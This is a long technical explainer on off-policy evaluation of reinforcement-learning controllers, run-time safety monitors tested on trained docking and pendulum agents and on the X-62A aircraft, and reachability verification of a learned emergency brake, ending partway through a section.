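Ordinary importance sampling cannot evaluate a deterministic policy with continuous actions. Suppose DDPG's actor would steer exactly 3.1 degrees left. The recorded car, with its exploration noise, might have steered 3.1004 degrees, but the chance that it steered exactly 3.1 is zero. The target policy would therefore have taken almost none of the recorded actions. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (Kallus and Uehara, 2020) explains that the ratio importance sampling needs does not exist in this case. The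 same problem arises if a developer trains a policy with SAC or PPO and then switches off its randomness.

One fix is to count recorded actions that are close to the one the actor would choose, by replacing $\pi(a \mid s)$ with a narrow bell curve centered on that choice. A wider curve uses more of the data but approximates the policy less accurately. For a single decision, Kallus and Uehara show that the average squared error with this method shrinks as $n^{-4/5}$ instead of the usual $n^{-1}$. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 therefore takes about 316 times as much data, instead of 100 times.

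If the evaluator repeats the repair at each of $H$ steps, the squared error shrinks at the rate $n^{-4/(H+4)}$. With 100 steps, halving it would take $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) times as much data. Kallus and Uehara avoid this by estimating how often each policy visits each state instead of multiplying ratios along the episode. Lee, Guntara and colleagues also smooth the policy, but they learn from the data which differences between actions matter most (*Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*, 2024).

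### Training a new critic

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the ratios. The evaluator freezes the target policy and trains a new critic to predict its return. For each recorded transition, the target is

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_k\big(s_{i+1}, \pi(s_{i+1})\big)$$

and the next version of the critic minimises the squared distance from these targets:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_i \big(Q(s_i, a_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

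After many rounds, the estimate is the critic's average prediction over $m$ starting states:

$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Q\big(s_0^{(j)}, \pi(s_0^{(j)})\big)$$

If the policy is stochastic, the evaluator averages over its possible actions. The calculation is almost the same as DDPG's critic update, except that the actor stays fixed. It works with deterministic policies, shuffled transitions and unknown action probabilities, so it suits a replay buffer. However, when the target policy would take an action that is rare in the buffer, the critic has to extrapolate, and the resulting error is hard to measure from the same data.

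DDPG's own critic could produce such an estimate without extra work, but the estimate wouldn't be independent of the policy, because the actor learned to favour actions that the critic overrated. A new critic has errors that the actor did not train against, though it will have the same gaps in its data. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared the two kinds of critic for choosing among trained policies. For D4PG, a descendant of DDPG, the newly fitted critic tended to select better policies than the training critic. D4PG policies were also the hardest to rank, and their estimated order was poor on difficult locomotion tasks. For algorithms that stay close to the recorded behaviour, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks.

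### Using recorded returns to correct the critic

A doubly robust estimator starts from the critic's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \rho_{0:t}\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat V(s)$ is the critic's estimate for state $s$ when the target policy chooses the action. The final bracket measures how far the recorded reward and next state differ from the critic's prediction.

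Suppose an episode has one decision, the critic predicts a return of −20 for every action, and the recorded return is −22. With a weight of 1.5, plain importance sampling gives 1.5 × (−22) = −33, while the doubly robust estimate is −20 + 1.5 × (−2) = −23. With a weight of 0.5, the two estimates are −11 and −21. A good critic therefore makes the estimate much less sensitive to the weights.

The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is accurate if either the critic or the action probabilities are correct. If both are wrong, it can be worse than fitted Q evaluation alone. Jiang and Li also show that its variance can remain large even with a perfect critic when the rewards or the physics are random.

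### Testing the methods on simulated robots

In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) compared these methods on two collections of simulated control tasks. They ran each target policy for at least 1,000 episodes to measure its true value, then checked the estimates against that value.

The first collection, RL Unplugged, has nine tasks, from swinging up a pole to making a 21-joint humanoid run. Its data come from RL training runs and include successes and failures. The researchers trained the target policies from the same data, so these tasks resemble assessing a policy with the developer's whole training log. The second, D4RL, includes walking robots, mazes and a robot hand. Its data come from random behaviour, human operators, trained policies and replay buffers. The target policies mostly came from separate training runs, so their behaviour often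 differs from the behaviour recorded in the data.

Besides the three methods above, the benchmark tested running the target policy in a learned model of the physics. It also tested DICE and VPM, which avoid multiplying ratios by directly estimating how much more often each state-action pair would occur under the target policy than in the data. The table gives medians across tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means a method put the policies in the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than chance.

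| Method | Error, RL Unplugged | Rank correlation, RL Unplugged | Error, D4RL | Rank correlation, D4RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned physics, one variable at a time | 9.7 | 0.90 | not tested | not tested |
| Learned physics, all variables at once | 30.1 | 0.64 | not tested | not tested |
| Fitted Q, predicting a distribution of returns | 12.7 | 0.69 | not tested | not tested |
| Fitted Q, standard | 27.9 | 0.70 | 398 | 0.21 |
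| Doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 412 | 0.26 |
| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 604 | 0.23 |
| DICE | 31.4 | −0.11 | 530 | −0.19 |
| VPM | 46.2 | 0.01 | 586 | −0.05 |

The rank correlations can be compared between the collections, but the errors cannot, because they are in units of return, which differ. No method ranked the policies well on D4RL, where they differ more from the data. Importance sampling was at a further disadvantage because the researchers had to estimate the action probabilities and add artificial noise to deterministic policies.

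Results varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. Importance sampling had a rank correlation of 0.91 for the running humanoid but −0.72 for a ball-insertion task. When the best version of fitted Q evaluation did badly, it severely overestimated the value of poor policies. For an assessor, overestimation is more dangerous than underestimation because it can make a bad controller look acceptable.

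D4RL also includes replay buffers from partly completed SAC training runs. For each robot, the methods had to rank 11 policies saved during SAC training, with these rank correlations:

| Robot | Fitted Q | Doubly robust | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Ant | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | −0.19 | −0.37 | 0.65 |

With only 11 policies, these figures have standard deviations of about 0.24 to 0.39, so the differences between methods are uncertain. But an assessor with a buffer and no test episodes couldn't have known which method to trust for which robot.

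Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested 33 methods in eight environments and reached a similar conclusion. The most successful method, a hybrid that uses fitted Q evaluation, came within 10 per cent of the lowest error in only 30 per cent of conditions. Increasing the difference between the policies made estimates about 100 times worse, while a comparable increase in episode length, commonly believed to be the main problem, made them about ten times worse.

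Their environments had only a few discrete actions, so their results are less informative about robots than results from Fu and colleagues' tasks. But one of their warnings applies directly to robots trained with human corrections. If an operator reacts to something the sensors didn't record, such as a faint grinding noise, the methods may attribute the result to the wrong cause.

### Recent results from robot and driving logs

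*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adapted fitted Q evaluation to robots that use cameras. It used a pretrained vision network to process the images and another model to judge whether each recorded attempt had succeeded. In a test on a real robot arm, the data came from 150 human demonstrations and 100 attempts by an imitation-trained policy, all stacking coloured blocks. The method was used to estimate the success rates of three other policies, none of which had contributed to the data. Their true success rates were 33, 58.5 and 81 per cent, and the estimates had an average relative error of 7.5 per cent. The estimates also ranked the policies more accurately than three video models that predict what the robot's cameras would see.

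This is a good result for fitted Q evaluation, especially since the success model was only 83 per cent accurate on the real robot. But the three policies differed widely in performance. A relative error of 7.5 per cent is about six percentage points for the best policy, which is too large to distinguish a robot that fails once in 100 attempts from one that fails once in 1,000.

The estimates were also less accurate where there was little data. In a simulated test with chains of five tasks, the method estimated a 95 per cent chance of completing the first task, and the true figure was 96 per cent. For completing all five in a row, it estimated 54 per cent, and the true figure was 76 per cent. The data contained few examples of the situations in which the later tasks began.

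Driving logs can have larger gaps. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, tried to evaluate a SAC-trained driving policy from records of human drivers, using scenes of about nine seconds in the Waymax simulator. The score penalised collisions and leaving the road. Step-wise importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator diverged in every setting. Estimates based on how often the policies visit each situation remained stable, but increasing the logs from 500 to 2,000 scenes reduced their error by only about 6 per cent. Human drivers rarely entered some situations that the SAC policy often reached, and more human logs did little to fill these gaps, which the paper calls "audit blind spots".

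A small number of new trials helped much more. With 1,000 recorded scenes, adding 50 trials aimed at the gaps cut the error by 70 per cent. Running the target policy in the same 50 scenes instead cut it by 39 per cent. More old data could even increase the error. With 100 runs of the target policy, the error was a third higher with 2,000 recorded scenes than with 500, probably because the new trials made up a smaller share of the data.

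Developers sometimes use the term "off-policy evaluation" for open-loop tests, which only compare a policy's planned path with the recorded one. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) shows how misleading these tests can be. Of three driving policies, the one with the smallest error on recorded drives failed when it drove in simulation. The other two had larger errors but worked on real roads in openpilot, a driver-assistance system.

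### Confidence bounds

An estimate from old data is more useful with a bound on its error. If each episode's weighted result lies within a range of width $b$, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of $n$ independent episodes is within

$$b\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

of the true value. Suppose that an episode scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. In ordinary testing $b$ is 1, and estimating the success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes about 740 episodes. If weights can reach 13,800, the same guarantee takes about 140 billion recorded episodes.

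Tighter methods cap the largest weighted results. When results can't be negative, a cap can't raise their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), which trains controllers for public transport on flexible routes, uses high-confidence off-policy evaluation to calculate lower bounds on a policy's performance. Jiang and Li note that strict bounds are usually too pessimistic, so researchers often assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. This is risky when weights vary widely, because an estimate can look very precise if the sample contains none of the rare, heavily weighted episodes.

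*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using such intervals to decide whether to deploy a policy. A narrow interval above the old policy's value would favour deployment, while a wide one would mean the data can't support a confident claim. For a safety decision, the value would have to measure failures instead of reward.

Even a narrow interval is valid only if the data cover what the new policy does. Suppose 30 per cent of the new policy's episodes include an action that the old policy never took. No amount of old data contains those episodes, so importance sampling leaves out their outcomes. The average weight then approaches 0.7 instead of 1. An assessor can check this average, but with long episodes it may vary too much to reveal the gap.

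### Choosing candidates and stopping trials

The evidence best supports using old data to decide which policies to test. On RL Unplugged, the five policies that the best method ranked highest typically included one whose value fell short of the best available policy's by no more than 4 per cent of the full range of values. A developer with 50 saved policies could therefore test five of them instead of all 50. The estimates work better if the data come from varied policies, so a replay buffer's mixture of policies can help here, even though it makes the buffer a poor test record. In the economics experiment, data from a mixture of past policies covered the situations that the best candidate would reach, but data from one policy with randomised actions did not.

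Off-policy evaluation can also help developers stop a bad trial early. They can combine data from a new controller's first trials with older data, and stop if its estimated performance is clearly worse than the current controller's. An estimate that is too pessimistic loses them some time, but one that is too optimistic could let an unsafe controller continue, so a favorable estimate shouldn't replace the trial's other safeguards. The economics survey likewise calls for staged live tests before deployment.

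None of these results supports using old data to certify a low failure rate. Bounding the failure rate at one in 10,000 takes 30,000 test episodes. With 400-step episodes and the 55-to-45 preference in the earlier example, matching that precision would take roughly 1.6 million recorded episodes, even if the probabilities are known and coverage is full. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly concludes that off-policy evaluation can help select policies but cannot validate behaviour that the logs don't support.

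Old data can still make the final tests more efficient, as when Uesato and colleagues used falls from training to choose starting poses.

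## A safety monitor tested on 880 trained agents

When testing cannot show that a controller fails rarely enough, a developer can try to keep its mistakes from causing harm. Run-time assurance does this with a separate monitor, which checks each action before the machine carries it out and overrides any that would lead to an unsafe state. The monitor can be a short program of written rules that a reviewer can read, unlike the controller's neural network.

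In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers, or agents, to test how safety monitors affect learning. Many agents did well only while the monitor was running.

### Checking an action before it happens

In the simplest of the study's tasks, the agent balances a pendulum upright. The angle $\theta$ must stay within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical. Twenty times a second, the policy chooses a push $u$ between −15 and 15, and the angular speed $\omega$ and the angle change as follows:

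$$\omega' = \omega + 0.05\,(15\sin\theta + 3u), \qquad \theta' = \theta + 0.05\,\omega'$$

Checking that the angle is within the limit is not enough, because a pendulum at 0.99 radians that is moving outward quickly cannot stop in time. The monitor has to keep the pendulum in a safe set, a group of states from which it can always stay within the limit. To do that, the monitor has a backup controller, a simple rule that pushes back in proportion to the angle:

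$$u_b = -\frac{32}{\pi}\,\theta \approx -10.2\,\theta$$

Suppose the pendulum is at 0.9 radians and moving outward at 1 radian per second, and the policy requests no push. The monitor simulates one step with no push and gets an angle of 0.979 radians, which is within the limit. It then simulates up to 100 steps of the backup from that point. In this simulation, the backup pushes back hard, but the pendulum still reaches 1.015 radians. The monitor therefore rejects the request and applies the backup immediately, with a push of −9.2. The pendulum peaks at 0.911 radians and swings back.

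After the policy's requested action, a push of −15 on the second step could still have stopped the pendulum at about 0.98 radians. The monitor only simulates its own backup, which pushes less hard, and a weak backup makes a monitor more restrictive than it needs to be.

### Switching and filtering

A simplex monitor, like the one in this example, lets the policy act until the last moment, then switches completely to the backup. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the system safe. In the state above, it could replace the requested push of 0 with about −1.03, which is just enough for the backup to hold the pendulum afterwards.

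Filters often use a barrier constraint. Let $h(s)$ be a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then solves

$$u = \arg\min_{u}\,\lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(s)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it.

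In the study's other tasks, one spacecraft docks with another. Its speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance, which is 0.405 at 100 metres. Suppose the craft is 100 metres away and approaching at 0.305 metres per second, so $h$ is 0.1. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 per second, $h$ may fall by at most 0.01 each second. The limit falls slightly as the craft gets closer, which uses up a little of that allowance, so the craft may accelerate by at most about 0.0094 m/s². The thrusters can deliver 0.083 m/s², so the filter would cut a request for full thrust by almost 90 per cent. At 0.395 metres per second, it would allow hardly any acceleration.

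A monitor can define its safe set explicitly, with a formula engineers worked out in advance, or implicitly, by simulating the backup from the current state, as the pendulum's monitor does. Hamilton and colleagues combined each kind of safe set with simplex switching and with filtering, which gave four types of monitor.

### How the researchers trained the agents

The docking craft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target, and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. It earns 1 point for docking and a small reward for getting closer, and loses 1 point for a crash. There was a two-dimensional version of the task and a three-dimensional one. The researchers trained agents in five ways:

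- without a monitor
- without a monitor, but with a penalty for breaking the speed limit
- with a monitor
- with a monitor and a penalty each time it intervened
- with a monitor, recording its corrected action in the training data instead of the policy's request

Both docking tasks used all four monitors and all five types of training. The pendulum task used only the implicit simplex monitor and left out the speed-limit penalty. Using both PPO and SAC for each setup gives 88 combinations, and the researchers trained each combination with ten seeds. They then froze each policy and tested it 100 times, both with the monitor on and with it off.

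### What happened without the monitor

These are the success rates, in per cent, of the PPO agents in two-dimensional docking. The first number in each pair is with the monitor on and the second is with it off.

| Training | Explicit simplex | Implicit simplex | Explicit filter | Implicit filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 60 / 47 | 73 / 27 | 61 / 37 | 49 / 20 |
| No monitor, speeding penalty | 67 / 68 | 91 / 93 | 68 / 69 | 78 / 76 |
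| Monitor | 85 / 83 | 92 / 34 | 96 / 23 | 96 / 19 |
| Monitor, intervention penalty | 88 / 89 | 73 / 46 | 93 / 80 | 95 / 77 |
| Monitor, corrected action recorded | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its return and success rate drop sharply when the monitor is off. They highlight the agents trained with an implicit simplex monitor and no penalty, which succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the monitor and 34 per cent without it. Without the monitor, these agents broke the speed limit in an average of 148 steps per episode, out of an average of 176. The monitor enforced the speed limit during training, so the reward did not include it. A policy that always requested too much speed could therefore still do well.

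However, agents trained without a monitor showed a similar gap. They succeeded in 73 per cent of tests when the researchers added one and 27 per cent without it. Training with the monitor therefore didn't make the unmonitored policies worse on average. Much of the problem seems to come from leaving the speed limit out of the reward. Agents trained without a monitor but with a speeding penalty succeeded in more than 90 per cent of the same tests, with or without the monitor during testing.

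Penalising interventions reduced dependence in most cases, but not reliably. With the implicit simplex monitor, success still fell from 73 to 46 per cent. The penalty was only 0.001 points per intervention, or about 0.11 points for the 108 interventions in an average monitored episode, compared with the 1 point for docking. The researchers left larger penalties for future work.

They recommend explicit simplex monitors for training, but the comparison between monitors is noisy. The agents in the first two rows of the table trained without a monitor, so their success rates with the monitor off should be about the same in every column. Those rates range from 20 to 47 per cent in the first row and from 68 to 93 in the second. Differences of this size between monitors could therefore be due to chance. The drop from 92 to 34 per cent is firmer evidence because it comes from testing the same ten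 agents twice.

The published averages don't show how the failures were divided among those ten agents. Hamilton and colleagues take the larger standard deviations as evidence that only some agents became dependent. But a success rate of 34 per cent gives a standard deviation across episodes of about 47 percentage points, whether all the agents succeed equally often or a few account for all the successes.

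### Why dependence matters if the monitor stays on

If a policy depends on the monitor to stay safe, the system loses a layer of protection, even if the developer always runs the monitor. Suppose the monitor fails in one episode in 1,000. If the policy alone would also break the safety limit in one episode in 1,000, and the two failures are independent, both happen together in about one episode in a million. If the policy alone would break the limit in nearly every episode, both happen together in about one episode in 1,000.

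Tests with the monitor on can also hide an agent's weakness. The SAC agents trained on the pendulum with a monitor and no penalty never failed in 1,000 monitored episodes, but the monitor intervened 37 times. With the monitor off, their episodes lasted an average of 199.807 steps out of 200, and the reported spread matches a single failure after seven steps. Counting the interventions as near misses would have revealed the weakness in the monitored tests.

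### Whether PPO agents become more dependent

Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC, but PPO also benefited more from training with a monitor. In two-dimensional docking, for example, training with the explicit simplex monitor raised PPO's unmonitored success rate from 47 to 83 per cent. The researchers suggest that a monitor helps PPO by guiding it towards successful behaviour, but hinders SAC by keeping it from exploring unsafe actions.

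The docking results can't settle this, because no group of SAC agents docked in more than 6 per cent of the two-dimensional tests, so turning the monitor off could hardly lower their success rate. The researchers note that the rewards were chosen with PPO in mind, which helps explain why SAC struggled. Measured by return, though, SAC agents also depended on the monitor. For those trained with the implicit simplex monitor and no penalty, the average return dropped from about 0.5 to −49 when the monitor was off, mostly because of speeding.

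### Recording the request or the correction

If the policy requests a push of 0 and the monitor applies −9.2 instead, the developer has to choose which number goes into the training data.

SAC stores that number in an ordinary transition, while PPO also stores the policy's probability of choosing it. If the data contain the request, both algorithms learn that a push of 0 in this state is followed by a swing back to safety. This is true while the monitor is running, but it can teach a policy to make unsafe requests.

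Recording the correction suits off-policy learning better. The push of −9.2 caused the swing back, and SAC's critic can learn from that no matter what chose the push. But the critic gets no data about the push of 0, so its estimate of that action's value may be a guess.

For PPO, a monitor's corrections cause the same problem as a human operator's, because the policy didn't choose them. If the policy's pushes are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a push of −9.2 is extremely unlikely. Moving the average 0.1 towards that push makes it about 2.5 times as likely, well over the 20 per cent change at which PPO's clipping typically takes effect. The same move changes the probability of a push one standard deviation from the average by about 10 per cent.

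The pendulum results fit this explanation. Without the monitor, the SAC agents trained on corrected actions kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps in every test. The PPO agents averaged 65 steps, although the pendulum had stayed up every time with the monitor. But PPO's discount factor was zero in this task, so the way it recorded actions may not be the only cause. Hamilton and colleagues instead suggest that the interventions near the limits kept PPO from exploring other options.

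In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared ways of recording actions for agents trained with PPO, SAC, TD3 and DQN, using ten seeds each. On a simulated quadrotor, recording the action the agent requested and penalizing each intervention gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the corrected action made training worse when the monitor replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, especially clearly with PPO. They recommend recording corrected actions only with off-policy methods.

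A filter can also hide how unsafe a request was. If the docking filter reduces every large thrust request to 0.0094 m/s², requests for 0.02 and 0.08 have the same result, so training on those results does not favor the milder one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, and they cite 2025 experiments on real quadrotors that confirmed its benefit.

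Other studies are more positive about training with filters. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports faster learning, no violations during training and better final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not lower the best performance a policy can eventually reach. Both results are for the policy and filter working together, so they don't show that the policy would be safe if the filter failed.

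### Certifying the monitor instead of the network

Some engineers propose certifying only the monitor, because its guarantee covers any action the policy might request. If the pendulum's monitor works correctly, the network could output random numbers and the pendulum would still stay within 1 radian. Retraining the network would not affect that guarantee, whereas engineers relying on ordinary test evidence would have to collect it all again.

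The guarantee depends on the model the monitor uses to predict what will happen. In the earlier example, a requested push of −1.1 would pass the check with a predicted peak of 0.999 radians. If the motor delivers 10 per cent less force than the model assumes, the pendulum reaches 1.008 radians and exceeds the limit. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but they need to know how large the errors can be. Krasowski and colleagues say the approach is applicable only with a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour and uncertainty of the real system.

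The monitor also needs accurate sensors. If the pendulum's angle sensor reads 0.02 radians too low, the monitor will accept actions that take the real pendulum past the limit. For a car, the bigger problem is probably an object the sensors miss altogether, because no calculation of stopping distance can account for it.

Another monitor can check the model itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) start with a controller that a computer has proved safe for a model of the physics, and let the learning program choose only among its safe actions. After each step, a second check compares what happened with what the model predicted. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The model predicts a speed of 19.4 metres per second, so a measurement of 19.8 suggests the road is slippery.

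The check can detect that the proof no longer applies only after the car has failed to slow down as expected. Fulton and Platzer's method then lets the program choose any action, including unverified ones, because the model can no longer be used to tell which actions are safe. They tested the method on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, where the program learned to move the system back towards conditions that the model covered.

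Even a correct monitor enforces only the limits its designers wrote down. In the docking task, the speed limit at 20 metres is 0.241 metres per second, but arriving faster than 0.2 metres per second counts as a crash. A craft could therefore obey the monitor's speed limit and still crash. Finding such gaps requires testing the whole system, even if the monitor is proved correct.

### Monitors and AI agents on a fighter jet

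The US Air Force has flown both safety monitors and AI agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a barrier-function monitor to supervise a controller trained by RL in a simulation of the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes real flights with a related monitor in September 2024, in which a human pilot took the place of the AI and deliberately tried to break the limits.

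Their monitor repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, to see whether the aircraft could still escape safely. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ measures how much room is left, and $\beta$ sets how late the monitor intervenes. If the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a forbidden area, the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it, and $\lambda$ is 0.9, the aircraft rolls away at 5 degrees per second.

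The monitor completed all 14 test points, which covered altitude limits, a boundary in the air, g-force limits and combinations of these, but the measured g-force went slightly over its 4 g limit. The monitor had capped the command correctly, but the real actuators' behavior was more complicated than its model assumed. Singletary and colleagues say a larger margin or a better model could fix this. They also stress that the safety guarantee depends on the model, which treats the aircraft as a point mass and leaves out wind.

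A pilot who tries to break the limits is a demanding test, but a network can change its commands much faster than a person can. Even if the tests were independent and representative of normal flight, fourteen successes would only put an upper bound of about 19 per cent on the failure rate. In a related experiment, the same approach brought a quadrotor travelling at more than 100 km/h to a stop before it crossed a boundary.

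In an earlier programme, the X-62A's AI agents flew simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming as close as 2,000 feet. According to the U.S. Air Force, the X-62A also carried safety pilots who could independently disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The flights therefore can't count as 21 tests of the same system.

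The latest official account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, covers two programmes flown in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. HAVE HOLIDAYS included an agent from an outside developer and tests of improved safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler doesn't report how often the rules intervened or whether the aircraft broke any limits.

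Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight HAVE HEAT flights. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so the failure rate is unknown. Sensing is also a more serious problem with live data, because earlier tests could supply an exact simulated position for the target. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* describes real sensor data as ambiguous, incomplete and noisy, and notes that all the test flights carry a human safety pilot. A collision-avoidance monitor using the same data could misjudge the other aircraft's position in the same way as the agent.

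## Proving a learned emergency brake safe

A run-time monitor checks each action while the machine is moving. If a controller is small enough, engineers can check it before installation, for every starting state in a given range. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) did this in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* for a simulated car that learned to brake for a stationary vehicle. Their result is a mathematical proof rather than a statistical bound on the failure rate, but the proof covers only 3.3 seconds of a simplified car's motion.

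### A brake trained with DDPG

The researchers trained the controller with DDPG in the CARLA driving simulator. In each episode, the car approached an obstacle at 90 to 100 km/h (25 to 27.8 metres per second), and the controller took over about 100 metres away. Fifteen times a second, the actor received the distance and speed and returned a braking force. The actor had hidden layers of 50 and 30 units and about 1,700 parameters, compared with 67,000 for the lane keeper. In one run after 1,000 training episodes, the car started at 25.6 metres per second, 97.3 metres from the obstacle, and stopped 1.9 metres from it after 8.5 seconds.

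Like the lane keeper's reward, this one does not rule out the worst outcome. A collision loses the controller 0.01 points per unit of impulse, while stopping more than 5 metres short loses it at least 20, so any collision with an impulse below 2,000 is penalised less than stopping too early. If the impulse is in newton-seconds, a 1.5-tonne car could hit the obstacle at almost 5 km/h before the penalty reached 20 points.

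Tran and colleagues therefore wrote a separate safety requirement. At every step, the time left before a collision at the current acceleration must exceed the time full braking would take. In their simulated car, full braking from speed $v$ takes about $v/12.5$ seconds and $v^2/25$ metres. From 25 metres per second, that is 2 seconds and 25 metres. A car still holding that speed 50 metres from the obstacle is 2 seconds from a collision, so it already violates the requirement.

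### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. For the brake, it starts with a range of distances and speeds and computes every braking force the network could return. It passes these forces through the vehicle model to get every possible next state, then repeats the process. If no state at any step violates the requirement, the car is safe whichever starting state in the set it begins in.

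*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact set of reachable states is generally intractable when the physics is nonlinear. Most tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain every reachable state. If the larger set is safe, so is the real one. If it includes an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the car may never reach that state.

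A tiny network shows how the over-approximation grows. Suppose that it slows a car to 4 metres per second, using two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,v-4),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,v-6),\qquad b=\max(0,\,h_1-0.5\,h_2)$$

The function $\max(0,x)$ is called a ReLU. The car starts at between 10 and 12 m/s. If its speed is $v$ and it brakes at $b$ m/s², its speed one second later is $v'=v-b$.

The simplest method keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. This gives 6 to 8 for $h_1$ and 4 to 6 for $h_2$. The braking is then between 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3 and 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 6, and the new speed is between 10 − 6 = 4 and 12 − 3 = 9. But at these speeds the formula simplifies to $v'=0.5v+1$, so the true range is only 6 to 7.

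The calculated range is too wide because it combines values that cannot occur together. The strongest braking takes $h_1$ from a car travelling at 12 metres per second and $h_2$ from one travelling at 10. The next step starts from the inflated range, so the error grows:

| Time | True speeds | Calculated speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 |
| 1 second | 6 to 7 | 4 to 9 |
| 2 seconds | 4 to 4.5 | −1 to 9 |

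After two seconds, the method cannot rule out that the car is still travelling at 9 metres per second or that it is rolling backwards.

Writing every quantity in terms of the same variable avoids this. If the starting speed is $11+\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, then $h_1=7+\alpha$, $h_2=5+\alpha$ and $b=4.5+0.5\alpha$. The new speed is $6.5+0.5\alpha$, so its exact range is 6 to 7. Tran and colleagues used star sets, which do this with many variables at once. However, the analysis has to split a set whenever a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. For speeds between 5 and 7, for example, $h_2$ is zero below 6 and positive above it, so the analysis has to follow two sets. The number of sets can grow quickly over many steps.

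### Which speeds the researchers proved safe

The simulated car uses a second network, with 80 units, to convert the speed and braking force into an acceleration. Two earlier methods lost the relationship between these inputs, and their sets became too large to be useful after two steps. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes large over-approximation errors as a frequent problem with early methods.

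Star sets stayed accurate for 50 steps. The exact calculation took 831 seconds. A faster version, which encloses all the sets in a single box after each step, took 104 seconds and gave almost the same result.

The researchers then divided the distances into 10-metre bands and raised the starting speed in each until the proof failed. The last column below shows the result of their formula for full braking at the shortest distance in each band.

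| Distance to obstacle (m) | Highest speed proved safe (m/s) | Full braking could stop from (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 16 |
| 20–30 | 7 | 22 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 27 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 32 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 35 |
| 60–70 | 19 | 39 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 42 |
| 80–90 | 24 | 45 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 47 |

A car that starts faster than the proved speed may still avoid a crash. The proof may fail above that speed because the controller brakes too gently, the requirement is stricter than necessary, or the calculated set is too large. Even in the furthest band, the proof only covers speeds up to 26 metres per second, although the controller trained at up to 27.8.

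### What the proof leaves out

The vehicle model has two equations, plus the network that calculates the acceleration $u$:

$$d' = d - \tfrac{1}{15}v,\qquad v' = v + \tfrac{1}{15}u$$

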